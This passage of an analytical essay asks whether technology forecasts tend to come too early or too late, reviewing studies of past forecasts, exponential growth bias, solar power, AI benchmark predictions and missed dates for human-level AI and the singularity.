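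Mullins removed twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years before calculating the averages. Nine of the twelve events came early and three came late, so including them would move the mean further in the early direction, to about −1.8 years. But five of the nine early events had happened before the forecast. In 1964, for example, RAND's experts expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The analysts suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts, which seems likely, since RAND's experts presumably knew about the bazooka.

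Mullins gives a success rate for technology forecasts, but no average signed error. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded under the 30% rule. This is far better than the 14% in the earlier study, but the choice of documents may explain much of the difference. Two NASA reports on space supplied 65 forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, only 13 of the other 63 succeeded, or about 21%.

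That is also the rate Mullins calculates for a random guess, assuming an event is equally likely in any of 59 years. But the 21% is an average over all horizons, and the allowed window widens with the horizon. On the same assumption, a guess ten years ahead would succeed 12% of the time and a guess 36 years ahead would succeed 38% of the time. The ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, nearly three times as often as guesses would. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded 37% of the time, compared with an average of about 31% for guesses at horizons of 21 to 36 years. Forecasting skill therefore fell substantially at longer horizons, even though the success rates were similar.

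Mullins also claims that every method did better than guessing, but this doesn't follow from the test. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time. The test showed that this was not significantly worse than the 21% expected from guessing, which doesn't mean it was better.

The NASA forecasts based on trends described in words are the closest the study comes to measuring whether technologies arrive earlier or later than forecast. They all come from one report on space technology, and the 25 events with known dates happened, on average, less than half a year earlier than forecast. This gives some support to the view that early and late errors balance, although one agency forecasting its own field is a narrow sample.

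### Information technology and physical technology

William Halal's TechCast project forecasts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that its errors averaged "+3/-1 years" at a ten-year horizon. They don't explain the plus sign, but if it means that the technology arrived later than forecast, the forecasts lean slightly towards dates that are too early. According to the National Academies of the United States, TechCast relies on volunteer experts for its forecasts, and experts also seem to have judged whether each technology had reached 30%. The small errors therefore depend partly on how strictly one set of experts judged the forecasts of another.

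Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory studied much longer-range forecasts. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically advanced country.

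The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as vehicles, weapons and protection, averaged 0.65. This gap matches Albright's finding about computers and communication, and Kott and Perconti's statistical tests suggest it is unlikely to be due to chance.

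The average of 0.76 at horizons of twenty years or more and Fye and colleagues' 14% seem to conflict because they measure different things. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a guided mortar round would exist in 2020, and one went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti's experts would give the forecast full marks, but it would fail under the 30% rule because the round arrived fifteen years early and the rule allows only about seven. A high mark for availability by a deadline is therefore compatible with many technologies arriving much sooner than forecast.

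Kott and Perconti's marking was also generous in some respects. When a forecast said something might be possible if research went well, they reworded it to say that the thing would exist. This could lower a cautious forecaster's score, but it also let a lucky speculation earn full marks. Their list also contains opposite forecasts. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles, so at least one of them was bound to be right or nearly right.

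The difference between information and physical technologies complicates the claim that errors balance. Suppose computing technologies usually arrive five years earlier than forecast and medical ones five years later. A study with equal numbers of each would find a mean error of zero, even though both sets of dates need correcting. Kott and Perconti's marks can't show whether this is happening, because they don't measure how early or late a technology arrived, but they are a reason to distrust an average over all technologies.

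### Events that have not happened

A more serious problem is that a forecast's timing error can't be calculated until the event happens. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts whose dates have all passed, 30 events came early, 30 came late, and 40 haven't happened. A researcher who averages the errors can use only the 60 events with known dates, and finds an even split between early and late. But the other 40 are also late, even if they never happen, which makes the full count 70 late and 30 early. Since more than half of the events are late, the median error is also in that direction.

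Mullins counted forecasts whose events had not happened as failures in the success rates, but left them out of the average signed errors. Fye and colleagues probably did the same, because their statistical tests came from the 2011 and 2012 projects. Kott and Perconti gave an unrealised technology a low mark, usually zero, which lowered their average, but they did not estimate how late it was. For Halal's forecasts, they report only the errors, not how many technologies had failed to reach 30% adoption.

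Mullins's study has no event date for 187 of the 423 forecasts left after removing the outliers, or 44%. If the 236 events with dates were evenly split between earlier and later than forecast, and the other 187 were all late, the forecast date would have been too early in about 305 of the 423 cases, or 72%.

That is too harsh, because many of the 187 forecasts are not overdue in any useful sense. One forecast in the collection said the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000. If growth was lower, the forecast was wrong, but it can't come true later. Other forecasts said that a current situation would continue, and when it didn't, the analysts deliberately did not look for a date. Most of the forecasts concern subjects such as population and the economy, where these cases are common. Mullins doesn't separate them from forecasts of technologies that people are still waiting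 for.

The experts' forecasts show most clearly how much the missing dates matter. All but one come from RAND's 1964 survey. The 19 events with known dates came six years early on average, so by that measure the experts were too pessimistic. But 39 of the 58 forecasts, about two-thirds, were still unrealised in 2018 and so had no event date. That share conflicts with Fye and colleagues' conclusion that experts are best at predicting *whether* an event will happen, though a single survey is not enough to overturn it.

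Counting only events that have already happened also makes forecasts look too late. A researcher who checks in 2018 on a 1967 forecast for the year 2000 can find that the event came up to 33 years early but at most 18 years late. Suppose 100 such forecasts each give the correct median date, and each event has the same chance of happening every year. By 2018, about 50 events will have come early and 16 late, and 34 will not have happened. Three-quarters of the events that have happened will be early, although the forecasters had no bias.

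In this example, an even split among the dated events would be a sign that the forecast dates were too early. Real events don't have a constant yearly chance, and the effect is smaller for short forecasts checked decades later. But the effect always works in the same direction, so the even split that Fye and Mullins found is weaker evidence against the lateness view than it appears.

### When a deadline becomes a date

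The early errors also depend on how the analysts read the forecasts. Mullins's rules treat "by the year 2000" as a forecast for 2000 itself. If someone wrote in 1967 that a device would exist by 2000, and it appeared in 1980, the forecast was true, but the rules give it an error of −20 years and count it as a failure because 1980 falls outside the window of 1990 to 2010.

The forecaster may have expected the device before 1980. If they were as confident as Kahn and Wiener, their median date was around 1977, by the rough calculation in the previous section. A device that came in 1980 would then be three years later than the forecaster's median but count as twenty years early in the study.

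Another rule has the opposite effect. If a forecaster predicted in 1967 that something would happen within the next thirty years, the analysts measured the error from the middle of that period, 1982. An event in 1995 would get an error of +13 years, even though it happened within the thirty years. Mullins doesn't report how many forecasts used each wording, so we can't tell which rule had more effect. The mean error of −1 year could easily result from mixing the two rules.

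### Technologies that nobody forecast

Lists of past forecasts also leave out technologies that appeared but that no forecaster mentioned, since there is no forecast to check and so no error to count. Kott and Perconti think this is perhaps a far more serious limitation of research like theirs than the difficulty of scoring vague statements. They argue that for an army, failing to foresee a weapon is as serious as expecting one that never comes.

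In the example of 100 forecasts, suppose another 40 technologies had arrived that nobody predicted. If asked about them, the forecasters might have named a later date or said "never". Counting all 40 as early arrivals would bring the totals to 70 early and 70 late, and the apparent bias would disappear.

But the number forty is arbitrary. Nobody can list every technology that people failed to predict, and the count would depend on whether, for example, a mobile phone is one unforeseen technology or a dozen. We also don't know what date a forecaster would have given for something they had never imagined. The omission makes forecasters look more eager than they are, but we can't say by how much.

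Mullins's collection also has no forecasts that an event will *not* happen before a certain date, whereas Brooks made many. Such forecasts can be wrong only if the event happens early, so leaving them out removes a class of early-arrival errors.

Both gaps matter a great deal for judging whether people underestimate technological change in general, but less for correcting a date that someone has already named. Kurzweil predicted a singularity by 2045, so the relevant record is of other events people predicted, including those that never happened. An unforeseen technology could still bring the singularity forward, for instance by making one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence much easier. That is a reason to allow for earlier dates, but not to ignore predictions that are overdue.

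### How much old forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser (2019), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by what he could learn from the study it had commissioned. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives seven reasons why little can be learned from old forecasts, and several of them affect the direction of errors as well as their number.

Many forecasts are so vague that analysts can't tell when they came true. RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades. An analyst could therefore score the forecast as right or as far too early, depending on the number they chose. In Mullins's study, 41% of the forecasts with known outcomes needed at least moderate interpretation.

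Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast in Mullins's collection was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the analysts had to estimate the actual number from the trend because their two sources had no figures for that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so their success rates are hard to judge. Many had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who made or paid for even the most famous long-range studies later scored the forecasts in them.

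It is also usually impossible to tell how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster who says only that the world's population will grow can be right every time. Muehlhauser would like to compare each set of forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line extrapolation, but these usually don't exist. He isn't convinced by the random guesses that Fye's and Mullins's studies use instead. The assumption that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years has little to do with what an uninformed person would have guessed in 1964.

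His remaining reasons concern what we can infer from a difference once we find one. Forecasts from numerical trends may do better because the method is better, or because people use it for subjects that are easier to predict. We can't tell which without an experiment that assigns different methods to the same questions. Past forecasts may also be too different from the ones we now want to judge. Muehlhauser was thinking of Open Philanthropy's decisions about grants, but the problem is at least as bad for a singularity. Forecasters could predict the fuel economy of American cars in 2000 by extrapolating from earlier cars, but they have no earlier singularities to extrapolate from.

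These objections weaken the claim that forecasting errors balance out, but they also weaken the claim that technologies usually arrive later than forecast, since much of the evidence for that comes from the same sort of lists.

### A more favourable reading of the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts that the record is hard to judge but doesn't think it is bad. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he responds to people who dismiss forecasts of advanced AI on the grounds that past forecasters did badly. To avoid choosing writers who were famous for being right, he picked the three best-known science-fiction authors of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

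Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend behind it). The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Predictions of what technology could do | Difficult predictions |
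|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's predictions were about as accurate, but Karnofsky finds the correct ones less striking because in many of them Clarke expected fairly unexciting progress. Karnofsky considers Heinlein's record really bad.

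Measured accuracy depends heavily on which futurists are chosen. The essay *Futurist predictions* rates the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as only 3% accurate and finds those of John Naisbitt, who wrote about social trends, too vague to score. Karnofsky's three writers are not a random sample either, though he chose them before he knew their scores.

The scoring is also a weak test of timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Missing a deadline that Arb assigned tells us little about the author's sense of timing. Of the predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, had a definite date and concerned what technology could do. Eleven of these were correct, but a sample of 18 is too small to support any general rate.

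Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagree more about which question to ask than about the facts. Muehlhauser takes Kahn and Wiener's 45% as a sign of gross overconfidence. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks being right 40–50% of the time on interesting questions shows real foresight. Karnofsky didn't ask Arb to estimate how confident the three writers were. Their dates need little correction if they thought each prediction slightly more likely than not, but were much too early if they were 90% sure.

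He argues that even a 50% success rate on hard questions would justify taking forecasts of advanced AI seriously. That may be so, but estimating when advanced AI will arrive also requires knowing how long the failed predictions took to come true, and Arb marked them only as incorrect.

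## The case that fast-improving technologies arrive sooner than forecast

Kurzweil thinks most people expect the next ten years to bring as much progress as the last ten. A technology that improves by a constant percentage every year will make much more progress than that, so people forecast that it will arrive later than it does.

### How people extrapolate exponential growth

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth *exponential growth bias*. In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a few years of figures for a growing quantity and asked them to predict a later one. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the answers were less than half the correct figure and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it.

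*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of such a series. An index rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980. Someone who instead adds the latest yearly increase, 93, five more times will predict only 613. The same method would predict that the index reaches 22,026 in 2210, 230 years too late.

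Most people allow for some acceleration. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that people's answers fit exponential growth, but with less than a fifth of the true exponent. With exactly a fifth, the index would take 25 years to reach 22,026 instead of five, and the forecast date would be 2000. Showing people more of the series did not improve their answers.

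*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and an example of how easily experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth themselves. But later experiments found the same bias. For *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) surveyed 227 Swiss university students during the first wave of Covid-19, none in fields such as mathematics or physics. They asked the students to estimate, without a calculator, how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days.

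| How the question described the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

The bias persisted even though more than four-fifths of the students thought most of the others had answered too low. But the size of the error depended heavily on the question. When growth was slow and the students knew the doubling time, the median answer was slightly too high. Engineers usually describe progress in computing by its doubling time, so they may be less prone to the bias than people who think in yearly percentages.

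The bias is also smaller for quantities that fall. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students exponentially shrinking series and asked some of them when the quantity would reach a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980, five years after the last figure. Even answers at about the 75th percentile were 1980 or 1982, at most two years late. Exponential growth bias therefore better explains forecasts that underestimate how much of a technology people will build than forecasts that overestimate its price.

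It also gives no reason to move Kurzweil's date earlier. He calculated 2045 by assuming exponential growth in computing, so the date already includes the correction he recommends to others.

### Solar power

Unlike the students, professional forecasters have computers and decades of data, but many of them still underestimated solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, fourteen years early, and had around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied adding an average of about 10.5 gigawatts a year, a rate the world had already exceeded in 2010.

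The agency can reply that its main projections assumed no major new policies, whereas several governments later subsidised solar power generously. Defenders of the 1980 goal for fusion also point to government decisions, but they say those decisions delayed fusion, whereas the subsidies made solar power arrive sooner.

Forecasts of solar costs were no better. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models for planning energy systems. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Actual costs fell by about 15% a year.

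The average projection had the cost of solar power falling by 2.6% a year, which would reduce it by 23% over ten years. It actually fell by 15% a year, which reduces it by 80% over the same period. At the projected rate, an 80% reduction would have taken about 61 years, so solar power became that cheap roughly half a century sooner than projected. Some modellers also assumed that the cost would never fall below a certain floor, but it repeatedly fell below these floors.

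The errors about capacity and cost reinforced each other because of Wright's law, under which every doubling of a technology's total production reduces its cost by a fixed percentage. *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020) uses this law to predict solar prices. If the percentage is 20%, going from 23 to 244 gigawatts, which takes about 3.4 doublings, would cut the cost by slightly more than half. Under the agency's projection, this reduction would have come by 2030, but the world had built enough panels for it by 2016.

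*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a better method would have avoided such errors. It compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from simple statistical models. Some models used Wright's law, and others used a version of Moore's law in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often.

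But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Extrapolating an exponential trend can therefore still give a date that is too late if the trend speeds up. In principle, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity could be too late for this reason.

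Six energy technologies are a small sample, and the same policies affected several of them. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Laura Diaz Anadon, who worked on the study, cautions that it covered one period and a group of related technologies. The underestimates may therefore be closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones.

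Experts may also avoid forecasting a steep fall in costs because it sounds foolish. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, said in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts who predict an 80% fall in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", although solar costs had already fallen that fast. Independent experts may therefore name late dates to protect their reputations, unlike promoters, who attract investors by naming early ones. The habit seems to persist, since many cost projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic in 2025, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

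Solar power is an example chosen with hindsight, since we already know how well it did. If we pick the technologies that improved fastest, most old forecasts about them will be too low even if the forecasters had no bias, just as forecasts of lottery winners' incomes would be. The claim can help correct a forecast date only if it is about technologies that were already improving fast when people made their forecasts.

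Solar power meets this stricter condition. Its cost has fallen by about 10% a year over several decades, as Way and colleagues note. A forecaster in 2010 who assumed that rate would continue would have predicted a 65% fall by 2020, much closer to the actual 80% than the models' 23%. But the rate could have slowed. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main raw material for most panels, had become much more expensive.

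### Flight and nuclear energy

Some of the most famous technologies that arrived early followed no trend that anyone could have extrapolated. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes several cases, which the philosopher Toby Ord used again in *The Precipice* (2020). In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading expert on the atom, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". In Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he oversaw the first one.

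Ord concludes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but that we shouldn't bet our lives on them. Michael Aird, a researcher who worked with the group Convergence Analysis, agrees but argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) that Ord's examples are weaker than they look.

Fermi said that by a remote possibility he meant ten percent. If he was right about such odds, one in ten of the things he called remote should happen, and the chain reaction may have been one of them. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard so much that he looked for a way to prove it wrong, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. Rutherford may even have been trying to hide a possible weapon. The story about Wright comes from a speech he gave in 1908, when he was famous. He may have embellished it, or his original forecast may only have expressed frustration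 after a bad week.

Commenters on Aird's essay defended the examples. One pointed out that if a dismissal can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even less predictable than Ord claimed. Another argued that Fermi, even at ten percent, still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he produced one, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how often experts' forecasts are too late, which is what Aird wanted to know.

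Aird's objection to the choice of examples is harder to answer. People who look for embarrassing forecasts will find a handful whether experts are right 1% or 99% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that even selected examples are informative if they come from a small group. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took almost everyone by surprise. This is enough to support Ord's warning against certainty, but the other 98% could still have arrived late, and even flight came decades later than some people had predicted.

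Rutherford's mistake does suggest one reason experts might name dates that are too late. He was right that firing particles at atoms one by one was a hopeless way to get energy, but Szilard's chain reaction was a different method. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often make this mistake. They show that one way of building something will fail and conclude that nobody will build it, although only one way has to work, as with Vinge's four routes.

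### Forecasts of AI test scores

Forecasts of AI progress avoid some of these problems, because people wrote them down in advance and agreed on how to score them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

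Four of the 38 concerned AI test scores or competitions. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes.

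| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad question also asked for a date. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so their signed timing errors were −5 and −10 years. These are large errors for forecasts of only eight and thirteen years ahead.

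Even people who followed AI closely were unsure whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, put it below 8%, according to the description of Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

The forecasts improved as the event approached. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with another of its systems, came within a point of a gold medal. By March 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, although only fifteen people had taken part. That question required a publicly available model, and the models that first reached gold, in July, weren't available to the public. Waiting for such evidence makes the error smaller but leaves much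 less time to act on the forecast.

The four forecasting failures in the table share a cause. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, improved faster than the forecasters expected, which raised all four scores. The results are therefore good evidence that people underestimated language models between 2022 and 2025, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate fast-improving technologies.

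The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The machines removed about 10,000. So the forecasters weren't cautious about all technology, and making all their dates earlier would have made their climate forecasts worse.

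Hydrogen complicates the view that rapid improvement brings early arrival, because many people expected its cost to fall steeply, as solar power's did. *The structure of technological learning*, an analysis of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, explains why such a fall is hard to forecast for a young technology. Analysts have to decide, for example, whether factories in one region learn from those in another, and whether the cost of installing a machine falls as fast as the cost of making it. Different reasonable choices lead to very different forecasts, even with the same rate of learning. When people only hope that a technology will improve exponentially, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

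The tournament also gives some support to simple extrapolation. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend, although they also failed to beat one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts did better than most individuals but didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm.

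### What an early test result means for later dates

The main objection to this evidence is that a model can pass a test without being a transformative technology. A gold medal at the Olympiad changes nothing for most people. Companies also have strong reasons to train their models on the skills that well-known tests measure, so test scores can rise faster than a model's usefulness. Solar power shows a similar gap. Its price fell faster than experts forecast, but according to Quartz, politics and opposition from established energy companies slowed the wider switch to renewable energy.

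People who think AI forecasts are too late can reply that the forecasters in the tournament had agreed to predict a specific Olympiad result, not transformation, and still named a date that was five or ten years too late. A critic who says afterwards that the Olympiad was never important is replacing the event they agreed to predict with a different one.

The reply successfully defends the score, but how it affects other dates depends on why people chose them. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later. The second group may have chosen a later date partly because they expected slow progress on tests. If scores then rise sooner than they expected, they have a reason to bring that date forward.

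Others expect a long wait because they doubt that the tests measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI sees this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. He can accept that models passed the Olympiad years earlier than the experts forecast without changing his own forecast. To change it, he would need evidence that success on such tests carries over to ordinary work.

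## Predicted dates for human-level AI and the singularity, and how they have fared

Forecasts of test scores are only indirectly relevant to a singularity date. But people have been predicting dates for human-level AI and the singularity since the mid-20th century, and some of those dates have passed.

### Dates that have passed and dates still open

| Author and year | Event | Date named | Status in late 2026 |
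|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, 1960 | World population becomes infinite, if past growth continues | 13 November 2026 | Wrong: about 8.3 billion people, and growth is slowing |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Unrealised, 41 years overdue |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Unrealised, almost 26 years overdue |
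| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Researchers have largely solved the problem of creating AI | Within a generation, or about 1997 | Missed, though arguably coming true now |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers match the brain's processing power | 2020s | Roughly fulfilled, on his own estimate of the brain |
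| Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, with 50% probability | 2028 | Open |

Simon was an economist who helped found AI research, and Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Moravec is a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google.

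Minsky's date is the hardest to score. He wrote that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is thirty years, his prediction had clearly failed by 1997, though someone could argue from today's language models that he was only about three decades too early. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. That would be a far worse miss, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

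Simon also forecast an event that has since happened, so we can calculate the error in his date. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years late. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, recalls that in a book he wrote in the mid-1980s he forecast the same event for 1998, a year later than it happened. By then he could extrapolate from decades of improvement in chess programs, while Simon and Newell had had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

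The missed dates for human-level AI are weaker evidence that such forecasts tend to be too early than they seem, because until it arrives, every forecast that comes due must be wrong and none can be shown to be too late. Suppose a hundred forecasters in 1965 had each named a different year from 1966 to 2065, and human-level AI arrives in 2035. At the end of 2026 we would count 61 forecasts that were too early and none that were too late, although 30 of the hundred would turn out to be too late. The missed forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky also concern much the same event, so they amount to little more than one failure.

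Recent forecasters have missed nearer dates. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false but cautions that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge.

### A population curve that becomes infinite

The most exact date in the table comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because individuals compete for food. The three supposed that a larger human population grows faster, because people can communicate and cooperate, and more of them together cope better with their environment.

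If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then the number of people added each year is proportional to N²:

dN/dt = cN²

The solution is N = K/(T − t), where t is the current year and K and T are constants. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without limit. This curve is a hyperbola, and T is what mathematicians call a singularity. The best fit to the 24 estimates was very close to this simple form:

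N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The decimal .87 of a year falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday.

Exponential growth never produces such a date, because a population that doubles every 32 years is finite in every year. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. With 64 years to go, the population doubles in 32 years, then 16, then 8. The series 32 + 16 + 8 + … adds up to 64, so infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

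| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For thirty years, population ran slightly ahead of the forecast. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fallen, while the forecast required it to reach 2.7% by 1990 and 6% by 2010. In 1990, the forecast would still have seemed on track to someone who checked only the population total, even though the growth rate showed that it was failing. Likewise, if a singularity forecast depends on accelerating progress, the quantity it tracks can stay on the predicted curve for decades after the acceleration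 has stopped.

Growth slowed because people in country after country began to have fewer children. The essay *1960*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), says this broke a loop in which more people invented more technology and better technology supported more people. He suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. That is speculative, but if he is right, the hyperbola failed because one link in the loop broke, and a forecast of accelerating AI progress could fail in the same way.

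Counting this as a failed forecast is a little unfair. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote only that population would become infinite if it kept growing as before, and they wanted governments to reduce the average family to just over two children. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek".

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a curve to population growth, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, and claimed to be able to predict doomsday to within about ten years. It also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. These margins cover errors in fitting the curve to the data, but not the possibility that growth would stop following the curve, which is what happened. A narrow range around any extrapolated singularity date has the same weakness.

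### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this with a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common, but 34 of the 95 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

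If forecasters writing at different times were all estimating the date of the same event, their dates should cluster around a calendar year, not a fixed number of years after each forecast. Predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient for researchers because it makes their work seem relevant, but nobody can prove them wrong until late in their careers. Still, almost two-thirds of the predictions were not for about twenty years ahead, and Armstrong and Sotala call their result for experts only weak evidence of a preference for that distance.

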